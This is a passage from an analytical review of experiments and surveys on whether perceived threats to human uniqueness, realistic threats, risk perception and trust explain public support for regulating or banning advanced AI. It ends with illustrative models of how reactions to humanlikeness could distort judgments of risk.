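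Among people equally worried about jobs and safety, those who felt a greater threat to human uniqueness were no less supportive of research. Greater worry about jobs and safety still went with noticeably lower support when the perceived threat to uniqueness was the same. With a sample of about 300, the figure of −0.01 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, which leaves room for a weak link but not a strong one. These results fit the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues on disobedient robots, in which realistic threat was often the stronger influence on opposition to research.

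Poor measurement is unlikely to be the reason. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, answers to the identity statements were so loosely related to one another that the survey could have missed a real link. Here they were more closely related (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91) than answers to the realistic threat statements (0.82), so measurement error should have weakened the correlations with identity threat less. However, participants rated both threats just before answering the questions about funding, so a wish to be consistent may have strengthened the correlations.

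More seriously, the calculation would hide any effect that identity threat has through realistic threat. Suppose a woman watches the android and feels that little now separates people from machines. She concludes that an employer could replace her with a machine, so she opposes the funding. Her opposition began with a threat to human uniqueness, but she is no more opposed than someone who is equally worried about losing their job and has never thought about human uniqueness. Holding realistic threat constant would therefore make identity threat look irrelevant.

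The same correlations would appear if the influence ran in the opposite direction. Someone who fears for his job might agree with any negative statement about robots, including one about human uniqueness. Under either account, the correlation between identity threat and support should be about −0.29, and Yogeeswaran and colleagues found −0.30. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to change one threat while holding the other constant.

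### Support for bans on advanced AI

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues measured something closer to regulation in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, presented at a conference in 2026. In four experiments, a total of 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that calculates, searches for information and summarises it. The researchers varied whether Corion was autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

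They illustrated each quality with a short story about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came in and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The version without autonomy stayed off until someone needed it. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the version without sentience felt nothing.

Participants then rated two sets of three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One set measured perceived harm, including whether AI may harm future generations. The other measured support for bans on certain kinds of advanced AI, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and a ban on developing sentience in AI. The table shows by how many standard deviations each score changed. The figures for the last two experiments are approximations calculated from the published F statistics.

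| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | +0.28 | None detected | Not varied | Not varied |
| Second | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Third | 741 | +0.24 | None detected | None detected | −0.15 |
| Fourth | 1,451 | +0.11 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

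Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, although the effect was smallest in the largest one. Autonomy never detectably changed support for bans, but people who saw more harm in AI tended to support them more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. This agrees with surveys such as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found more support for regulation among people who considered AI a high risk.

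These findings can be reconciled by considering the size of the effects. In the fourth experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.58. Even if that correlation arose entirely because perceived harm increases support, we would expect support for bans to rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting such a small change reliably would take more than 8,000 participants. The experiments therefore do not settle whether people who come to see AI as more harmful also want more of it banned. They do suggest that learning about one autonomous machine barely changes people's views on policy.

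The statements about bans may also have matched the story poorly. Corion is an office assistant, and someone who finds it alarming has no particular reason to oppose AI-enhanced humans more strongly. A question about whether companies should need a licence to sell autonomous assistants might have produced a different result.

Sentience raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. The average effect across the three, with more weight given to larger samples, is close to zero. The researchers suggested two reasons why the effect reversed between the second and third experiments. ChatGPT had been released in the meantime, and the third experiment explicitly separated sentience from autonomy, which may have conflicted with how people normally think about the two.

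The second reason fits the results on perceived harm. Participants in the second experiment learned nothing about Corion's autonomy, but those who read that it was sentient rated it far more autonomous, by 1.64 standard deviations. They may have found a sentient AI harmful because they assumed it would act on its feelings. When later participants learned separately whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful.

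This does not explain why reading about a sentient Corion lowered support for bans in the third experiment. The simplest explanation is chance, because the effect was small and did not recur in a sample twice as large. But these participants were also more likely to think that AI deserves fair treatment, so some may have been reluctant to ban something they had begun to sympathise with.

The researchers also combined 42 effects from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, sentience had a larger effect (0.90 standard deviations) than autonomy (0.70). This doesn't show that apparent feelings matter more for policy, because the averages cover all seven outcomes, including ratings of how much of a mind Corion had. Those ratings changed enormously, while support for bans hardly changed.

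None of the experiments measured identity threat separately, so even a consistent effect on support for bans would not have shown whether concern for human uniqueness caused it.

### Humanlike wording and explicit warnings

Most people learn about AI from articles, and journalists often write about it as if it were a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether this affects readers' opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed responses from 815 who passed a reading test.

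Most participants read seven or eight pages from real articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which select videos and products for users). Hou and colleagues edited each text into two versions with the same facts. In one version of the language model text, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models.

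Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing is effective, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues then compared how much each group's answers had changed.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times more likely if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the humanlike and plain wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

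The evidence was less complete for language models alone. It favoured no difference on seven of the 13 measures, but was inconclusive on measures including the question about losing control of AI, where we would probably most expect humanlike wording to matter.

To check that a single reading session could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading them, participants thought AI was worse for society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). These Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. Participants' views on whether humans could lose control of AI did not clearly change, and the evidence favoured no change in how much work they expected AI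 to replace.

The result on safety testing is tentative because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, and there was no control group that read nothing. The later questions may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the reading. This doesn't affect the comparison between humanlike and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions. The change in views on AI's effect on society is more convincing because that question was the same both times.

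People who read the warnings also seemed to use more humanlike language when they later described a chatbot conversation, though the evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of about 2.7). If the finding holds up, fear can lead people to describe machines as humanlike, as well as the reverse. A survey that finds the two together could not show which came first.

Hou and colleagues did not measure support for regulation. Their closest question was about confidence in safety testing, but someone who loses that confidence might want stricter rules or might decide that rules based on tests are pointless. They also did not measure threats to human uniqueness, and replacing a few verbs in an article is a much weaker cue than a talking android. Their results suggest that what an article reports about AI's dangers matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least after one reading. They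 note that years of articles describing AI in human terms could still have an effect.

### Using AI and competing with other people

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found in *Rage Against the Machine?* that using ChatGPT made people less inclined to restrict AI, even though using a capable AI system might be expected to threaten human uniqueness more than reading about one does. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants did three tasks that might come up at work, such as improving an email about a dispute between colleagues. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and asked the others not to.

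Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use. This is one of the few experiments to measure support for something that clearly counts as regulation. If discovering that a machine can write like a person produced a strong demand for restrictions, support for limits should have risen.

However, Haslberger and colleagues did not measure identity threat, so some participants may have felt it and still thought a useful tool should stay available. The sample did not include people without accounts, who are probably more wary of AI. The experiment also took place when few workplaces had adopted these systems, and someone whose employer has since replaced colleagues with AI might respond differently.

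The ChatGPT group also became more supportive of progressive social policies, even though they did not think their own jobs were at greater risk. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to benefit personally but worried about other workers. Someone with that worry may want better unemployment benefits but no limits on AI. Realistic threat does not always lead to support for restrictions either. Haslberger and colleagues cite one experiment in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, and a series of others in which information about automation changed beliefs but not policy preferences.

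People can even become more willing to give up regulation if they think a threat comes from other people. Veitch, Claessens and Everett describe four studies from the United States, Britain and Australia in an abstract in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a meeting of European social psychologists. In two of the studies (762 participants in total), messages about rival groups developing AI made people feel more threatened but did not make them openly support deregulation.

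In a further study of 595 people, however, such messages about foreign competitors made participants more willing to tolerate a decision to revoke AI rules, and affected how they judged the leaders involved. The threat did not come from machines that resemble humans, but the result suggests that asking people directly whether they support a policy can miss a change in what they would accept from their government. The Corion experiments and those of Yogeeswaran and colleagues used only direct questions about policy support.

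### The experiment nobody has done

No published experiment appears to have changed people's sense of threat to human uniqueness and then measured their support for AI regulation. The link is therefore inferred from experiments that each test part of it.

On the psychological side, Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this link. They manipulated distinctiveness threat directly but did not ask about policy. Yan measured threat to uniqueness without manipulating it, and asked about working with AI.

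A study would not need to be large to detect a substantial effect. Suppose that articles like those Xu and colleagues used changed identity threat by 1.39 standard deviations, as much as they changed distinctiveness threat. Suppose also that identity threat affects support for regulation as strongly as it correlated with opposition to robotics research in 2016. Support for regulation would then rise by about 0.4 standard deviations, and an experiment with about 180 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,100 people, roughly twice the size of the largest Corion experiment.

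Telling participants that a machine has humanlike agency also implies that it could do more jobs and might be harder to control, so their support for regulation could rise for practical reasons rather than because they feel human uniqueness is threatened. Researchers could address this by giving everyone the same description of what an AI system can do, then telling some participants that these abilities are the essence of being human and others that they never were. A third group could read about job losses instead, which would let researchers directly compare the threat to human uniqueness with the threat to jobs.

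The researchers would also need to ask about several kinds of rules. People who feel that human uniqueness is under threat might strongly support a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines, because it helps keep the line between humans and machines clear. But they might feel no more strongly than anyone else about whether companies should test if their AI systems could help someone build a weapon.

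## What surveys show about the reasons people want AI regulated

Until someone runs that experiment, surveys are the main evidence on why people want AI regulated. They cover many more people than the experiments do, and several use nationally representative samples. But researchers can only compare the reasons they asked about, and none of the surveys discussed here reports a measure of identity threat alongside support for regulation. We can only see how much other reasons explain and whether any pattern in the answers points to human uniqueness.

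### How many people want AI restricted

Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that in September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly.

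*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 adults considered it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this about protecting the country's workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation. Protecting workers clearly concerns a realistic threat. Human control is more ambiguous, since people might want it to prevent accidents or because they feel that machines should not be in charge of people. The published results do not separate these reasons.

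Someone can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law about it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* measured support for regulation directly. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

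The change in American opinion is harder to measure. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which uses nationally representative samples of US adults. In mid-2023, 48.9% of respondents said the pace of AI development was too fast, compared with 64% in the 2026 poll. But 18.6% of the 2023 respondents chose "not sure", whereas 99% of the 2026 respondents chose one of the three main answers. Among people who gave an opinion in 2023, 60% said "too fast", so most of the apparent rise could come from the difference in answer options.

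*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Switzerland also became less accepting of AI between two waves of a survey.

Support for AI regulation is broad, but people may not care very much about the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that people rank AI low compared with other public issues. Someone who agrees that AI needs regulation may never have thought about it before being asked, and may have no particular reason for agreeing.

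### Perceived risk and trust

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested several explanations together, using the answers of 1,099 AIMS respondents from May to July 2023. They measured support for two kinds of policy:

- **Slowing AI down:** respondents rated public campaigns to slow AI development and government regulation that does so.
- **Banning advanced AI:** respondents rated bans on AI that is smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentience in robots and AI.

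Average support was 4.79 out of 7 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans. One of the three statements behind the first score, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", was worded in the opposite direction. Support for such regulation averaged 4.90, so opposition should have averaged about 3.10 if people had answered consistently. It averaged 3.40, which suggests that some people tend to agree with whatever they read, but not enough to account for the majority support.

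Bullock and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts support when the others stay the same. In the table, a value of 0.23 means people one standard deviation higher on that factor were 0.23 standard deviations more supportive. All the models also controlled for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

| Factor | Slowing down, without risk | Bans, without risk | Slowing down, with risk | Bans, with risk |
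|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | Not included | Not included | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support. Demographics and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

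Support for regulation was higher among people who trusted government and lower among people who trusted companies. This makes sense, since people want regulation more if they think governments can do it well and less if they think companies already behave responsibly. Trust in companies no longer reduced support for bans once the model included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that this trust matters mainly because people who trust companies see less risk.

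The result for trust in government needs more careful interpretation. Two of the three questions in the trust score asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the score mostly measures whether people think regulation would work. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trusting governments, the link with support fell from about 0.2 to 0.09 for both policies. On its own, the three-question score had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI down (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). The positive link appears only when the analysis compares people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI. People who trust governments usually trust companies and AI too, which makes them less keen on restrictions.

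Bullock and colleagues did not include identity threat in their analysis, but their measure of perceived risk could include it. They measured risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots and AI may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. The last three do not specify the kind of harm. Someone could agree that AI may harm future generations because he fears that his grandchildren will grow up thinking humans are nothing special, or because he fears that they will be unemployed, and both answers would be counted the same way in the regression.

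The influence could also run the other way, if people who already want AI banned exaggerate its dangers when asked.

### Support without fear

The link between perceived risk and support for regulation is much weaker in the seven-country survey than in the AIMS data. The seven-country survey measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, and the answers correlated at only 0.11 with agreement that AI requires regulation. In the AIMS data, perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for bans.

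The policies probably explain much of this difference. Someone who is excited about AI can still think it needs rules, as people do about medicines and aircraft, but would have less reason to want it slowed down or banned. Chinese respondents, for example, were the most optimistic about AI and also the most likely to agree that it requires regulation. In the regression in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. But people who saw it as neither scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, perhaps because they had not thought much about AI.

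The two surveys' findings on trust also differ. In the seven-country regression, support for regulation was not significantly linked to trust in government or in technology companies. If regulation can mean anything from safety labels to a ban, people who trust companies have less reason to oppose it.

Fear that humanlike machines threaten human uniqueness is a plausible reason for wanting AI stopped, but it is not needed to explain why people agree that AI requires regulation. Many people who agree see AI as an opportunity, so a poll with a broad question will include many supporters who feel no threat.

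Some of the agreement may not reflect views about AI. Support for regulation correlated more strongly with support for international cooperation (0.23) than with perceived AI risk. The questions about regulation and cooperation came one after the other and used the same scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the correlation may partly reflect a habit of agreeing. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check.

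### Jobs and income

People may want AI regulated because they expect to lose work or income to it. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI automation as replacing jobs increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology. These people may have found it easier to imagine how a machine could do the work.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, professionals, skilled office workers and manual workers were about as supportive of regulation as people outside the labour force, after accounting for other differences. This suggests that people don't mainly want regulation to protect their own jobs, because support would then vary by occupation. People with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher on support than those with low incomes, although they can usually cope better with losing a job. In the American data, however,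 income had no significant link with support for slowing AI down.

These results count against narrow self-interest as a reason, but not against concern about jobs. People can worry about other people's work, or about what mass unemployment would do to the country. That fits the AP-NORC finding that about 8 in 10 Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers, a larger share than could reasonably expect AI to replace them soon.

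Heinrich and Witko used a framing about jobs, not identity, but the two are hard to separate. Work makes many people feel useful, so news that a machine can do it may be threatening even to someone who would not lose any money. The researchers who asked about occupation did not measure this sense of threat. A widespread feeling that machines are making humans less special would also produce similar levels of support across occupations, because it concerns humans in general. The absence of occupational differences therefore fits both concern for other workers and identity threat.

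### Using AI and knowing about it

The ChatGPT experiment by Haslberger and colleagues offers better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers chose at random which British adults to encourage to use ChatGPT for three work tasks. Those adults were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than the others to agree that "AI poses a serious threat to humanity" or that the government should limit some forms of AI. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial to people like themselves and in general.

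All the participants already had accounts, but only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% never used it. The results were similar when the researchers left out frequent users. Among participants who did the tasks without ChatGPT, women were more likely than men to want government limits. Using ChatGPT seemed to reduce support for limits among both women and men, although there were too few women to rule out a difference in the size of the effect.

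The experiment did not measure identity threat. Participants answered the questions immediately after the tasks, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

Bullock and colleagues found that people with more exposure to AI and news about it were less supportive of slowing it down (−0.16), but this link disappeared once the analysis included trust in AI (0.04). This is consistent with the idea that exposure makes people less supportive of a slowdown by increasing their trust, but people who already trust AI may also use it more.

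Knowing about AI seems to affect support for regulation differently from using it. In the seven-country survey, people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation. One question asked them to identify a feared consequence of AI (the mass production of convincing fake videos), so the knowledge score partly measures whether people have heard about AI's risks. People can learn what ChatGPT is good for by using it to improve an email, without learning about the risks they would hear about in the news.

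### What people want the rules to do

Few surveys have asked people about rules that would keep humans and machines distinct. The main experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked each person to compare nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal combined three features that the researchers varied at random:

- **Purpose:** strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation.
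- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Having governments write the rules and applying the rules internationally each made a difference of only about 3 points.

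The preference for safety was almost the same for work, policing and warfare, even though the dangers are very different. It varied much more by country. It was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa, 9 in Brazil and 3 in India. In China it was 1 point, which could be due to chance.

People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as risky, found its effects unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences. This suggests that most people see AI regulation as a way to prevent harm and have not yet made it part of a wider political identity.

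The experiment did not measure identity threat, and none of the proposals mainly served to keep humans and machines distinct. A respondent who wanted chatbots to identify themselves as machines, or wanted only humans to serve as judges, had no matching proposal and would probably have chosen safety as the closest option. The result shows that people prefer safety to innovation, but not that they prefer safety to protecting human uniqueness.

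### AI that might feel

Questions about AI with feelings are more relevant to human uniqueness, because people distinguish themselves from machines more by feeling than by thinking. The AIMS survey has asked several such questions, and it defines sentience for respondents as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, 57.7% of respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The table shows support for this and other bans in 2023. The first column comes from a survey of 1,169 people in April and May. The second comes from the 1,099 people whose answers Bullock and colleagues analysed. These people had also answered more questions about the risks of AI.

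| Proposed ban | April–May 2023 | May–July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | Not asked | 64.4% |
| Artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | Not asked | 62.9% |

The rise from 57.7% to 61.5% may be due to chance, because it was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Anthis and colleagues made. The other questions in the later survey may explain part of the increase to 69.5%.

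Within the same sample, support for banning mixtures of humans and machines was 9 points higher than support for banning smarter-than-human AI, a larger gap than we would expect from chance. This is the most suggestive evidence in any of these surveys that people want AI regulated partly to protect human uniqueness. People thinking only about power and safety would probably be more willing to ban smarter-than-human AI, so the result fits better with defending a boundary between humans and machines.

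But there are other reasons to oppose hybrids and enhanced humans. Creating them would involve altering people's bodies, which raises concerns about medical safety, consent and whether only the rich would benefit. People may also see far more advantages in a very intelligent AI than in a hybrid. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons. Its questions about threat, like those Bullock and colleagues used, were about whether AI may be harmful.

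Some people might also support a ban on sentient AI to prevent the AI itself from suffering, which is almost the opposite of defending humanity's special status. In the same 2023 surveys, 71.1% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 67.9% agreed that we must avoid causing unnecessary suffering if a language model develops the capacity to suffer.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found much less support for bans. In May 2024, they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives and feels the world from its own point of view.

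| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public agreeing | Public disagreeing | AI researchers agreeing | AI researchers disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% | Not reported | 41% | 40% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
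| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | Not reported | 66% |

Each person in the later survey rated seven of 14 statements, chosen at random, so each figure for the public comes from about 410 people and has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. That margin is far too small to explain why 69.5% supported a ban in the AIMS survey and only 31% did in the later one. Undecided respondents don't explain the gap either, because support in the later survey rises only to 43% if we exclude them.

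The other survey questions probably affected how people answered those about a ban. Dreksler and colleagues drew their statements from a list that included milder measures, such as regulation and discouraging development, so people who wanted something done could support those and reject a ban. AIMS respondents rated several bans close together, in a survey with many questions about AI's risks. "Sentience in robots/AIs" may also sound more alarming than "subjective experience". Treating either figure as the true level of public support would be a mistake.

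As the Delta-Cray experiment might lead us to expect, 59% thought AI systems that can feel would be more dangerous. But the question was about danger to humanity, not whether humans would remain special. People may have assumed, as some participants in the Corion experiments seemed to, that an AI that can feel would also act on its feelings.

Two other findings bear on human uniqueness more directly. The public typically gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with 10% among AI researchers. Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of AI researchers thought required it.

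So the group that saw feeling as more distinctively human also wanted more restrictions, as the identity explanation predicts. But AI researchers also know more about the technology and earn their living from it, and either could explain why they want fewer restrictions. Dreksler and colleagues report no measure of identity threat that could help decide between these explanations. It would be more useful to compare members of the public who think a therapist must be able to feel with those who don't.

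### How much support identity threat could explain

The model by Bullock and colleagues left 54% of the variation in support unexplained. The reliability of the two policy scores (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 and 0.79) implies that a little over a fifth of the total variation is noise from imperfect questions. That leaves about a third for all the reasons the model omitted, including identity threat, distrust of the wealthy and concern about energy use. Identity threat could also account for some of the 46% that the model explained, if it leads people to see AI as harmful.

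Explaining why some people support AI regulation more than others is also different from explaining why most people support it. If everyone felt the same threat to human uniqueness, and it made them all want AI slowed down, a regression on a survey taken at a single moment would find no link between the two, because the threat would not vary.

A rough calculation can still suggest how much of this support might depend on identity threat. In mid-2023, 71% of AIMS respondents supported government regulation that slows down AI development. The calculation assumes that their attitudes follow a bell curve, and that identity threat affects them as strongly as it correlated with opposition to robotics research in the 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues (a correlation of 0.30).

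1. If 71% of people are supporters, the average attitude is about 0.55 standard deviations above the point that separates supporters from opponents.
2. Now suppose that everyone's sense of identity threat fell by one standard deviation. This is more than the gap of about 0.6 between people who saw the android outperform humans and people who saw the humanoid do so.
3. Average support would fall by 0.30 standard deviations, to 0.25 above the dividing point.
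4. On a bell curve, that corresponds to 60% support.

Even on these generous assumptions, which treat the whole correlation as cause and effect, a clear majority would still want AI slowed down. If we use the 2016 figure for people equally worried about jobs and safety (0.01), support would fall by less than half a percentage point. Neither number is a real estimate, because the 2016 study had no questions about regulation. Still, based on these numbers, identity threat seems unlikely to be the main reason the public wants AI restricted, though it could still matter in a close vote.

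It may be impossible to attribute a fixed share of support for regulation to identity threat. A woman might want AI slowed down because she worries about fraud, and also because she hates the idea of a machine that seems to love its users. If either reason is enough for her, she would still want regulation if the fraud stopped or if a company convinced her that its chatbot felt nothing. When most supporters have several such reasons, removing any one of them changes few minds, even if many people sincerely hold it.

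## Whether the threat distorts judgments of risk

Some people who want AI restricted may misjudge how dangerous it is, and a perceived threat to human uniqueness could be one cause. Distortion here means a change in perceived risk caused by something that isn't evidence of the actual danger.

Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, so we can't detect distortion by comparing people's beliefs with the actual risk, as we can for flying or smoking, where there are records of how many people die. In 2023, 48% of American adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to a survey cited in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would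 lead to outcomes such as extinction. The public looks more alarmed, but agreeing with a statement is different from estimating a probability, and the researchers could also be wrong.

Three tests avoid this problem, because they don't require us to know the true level of risk:

1. Does the cue that changed people's judgment carry information about danger?
2. Do their judgments change when the evidence about danger changes?
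3. Do they judge equally dangerous systems alike?

### When a cue carries information

A cue carries information about danger if dangerous systems have it more often than safe ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much the cue should change a risk estimate. Suppose that 10 in every 100 AI systems are dangerous, odds of 1 to 9, and that 60% of dangerous systems work without supervision, compared with 20% of safe ones. Because unsupervised work is three times as common among dangerous systems, learning that a system is unsupervised should triple the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. But if 30% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones have a face, seeing a face should leave the probability at 10%.

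These numbers are invented, and how informative a cue is also depends on what else people know. Someone who sees only a photograph of an android might reasonably guess that its makers have advanced technology. Once they know what the robot can do and who controls it, they learn much less from its face, though the face still matters for risks such as impersonation. The participants who rated photographs of androids knew almost nothing else about them, so their ratings are weak evidence of distortion.

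In the experiments on Corion, the fictional AI assistant, sentience made AI seem more harmful only when participants didn't know whether Corion was autonomous. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* gave preliminary evidence that descriptions of Corion affected perceived harm by making the assistant seem more autonomous. The reaction to sentience therefore looks more like a hasty inference that the AI is autonomous than a prejudice against sentient machines.

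Autonomy is relevant to judging risk, but participants may still have overreacted to it. The questions about harm concerned robots and AI in general, but Corion was a single assistant. Learning that one product can turn itself on should barely change anyone's view of a whole technology.

### Whether judgments follow the evidence

People who follow the evidence should worry more after a credible warning and less after credible reassurance. Hou and colleagues found that warnings about AI changed some opinions while humanlike wording hardly did, which is encouraging. But someone who believes every alarming article would also worry more after a warning. A better experiment would keep the tone the same and vary the quality of the evidence, for example by comparing a rumour with an incident that outside investigators had confirmed.

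Research on risk perception gives some reason to suspect that feeling threatened by AI could distort people's judgments of its risks. Paul Slovic and other psychologists have described an affect heuristic, a tendency for people to judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it. People who learn only that an unfamiliar technology is risky tend to conclude that its benefits are small, and those who learn only that it is beneficial tend to conclude that it is safe.

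Some findings on humanlike machines fit this pattern. The Portuguese participants who believed most strongly in human uniqueness rated robots with human features as less useful, less ethical and more dangerous. There is no obvious reason why a robot that can use language should be both more dangerous and less useful. A general dislike of such robots would explain both ratings, although someone could also reach both conclusions after careful thought.

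The affect heuristic can also make people too relaxed. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for three work tasks became less likely to think that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. Using ChatGPT to improve an email provides very little evidence about that threat. Some participants may have learned that ChatGPT was less capable than they had imagined, which would be relevant to the risk. Others may just have enjoyed using it and felt better about AI as a whole.

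### Comparing a friendly robot with a faceless program

A simple formula shows how a reaction to humanlikeness could change which machines people worry about:

perceived risk = *a* × hazard + *b* × humanlikeness

Hazard is how dangerous a system really is, *a* is how strongly people respond to that danger, and *b* is how much humanlikeness adds to their worry. The numbers in this example are invented. A friendly humanoid that greets hospital visitors has a hazard of 2 out of 10 and a humanlikeness of 9. A software agent that manages a company's servers and has no face or voice has a hazard of 8 and a humanlikeness of 1.

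If *a* is 1, the ranking depends on *b* as follows:

1. The humanoid's perceived risk is 2 + 9*b*, and the agent's is 8 + *b*.
2. The two are equal when 8*b* = 6, so when *b* is 0.75.
3. Above 0.75, people think the humanoid is more dangerous, although its hazard is only a quarter of the agent's.

| Value of *b* | Humanoid's perceived risk | Agent's perceived risk | Which seems more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
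| −0.2 | 0.2 | 7.8 | Agent |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | Agent |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | Agent |
| 0.75 | 8.75 | 8.75 | Neither |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | Humanoid |

The distortion matters well before it reverses the ranking. When *b* is 0.5, people still rank the two machines correctly, but an inspector who divided 100 hours between them in proportion to perceived risk would spend 43 hours on the humanoid, compared with 20 if there were no distortion.

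Dismissing AI as a clever trick could make the ranking more likely to flip, because a fairly mild reaction to humanlikeness can then reverse it. If people who dismiss AI this way give its real hazards only half as much weight, so that *a* is 0.5, the ranking flips once *b* passes 0.375.

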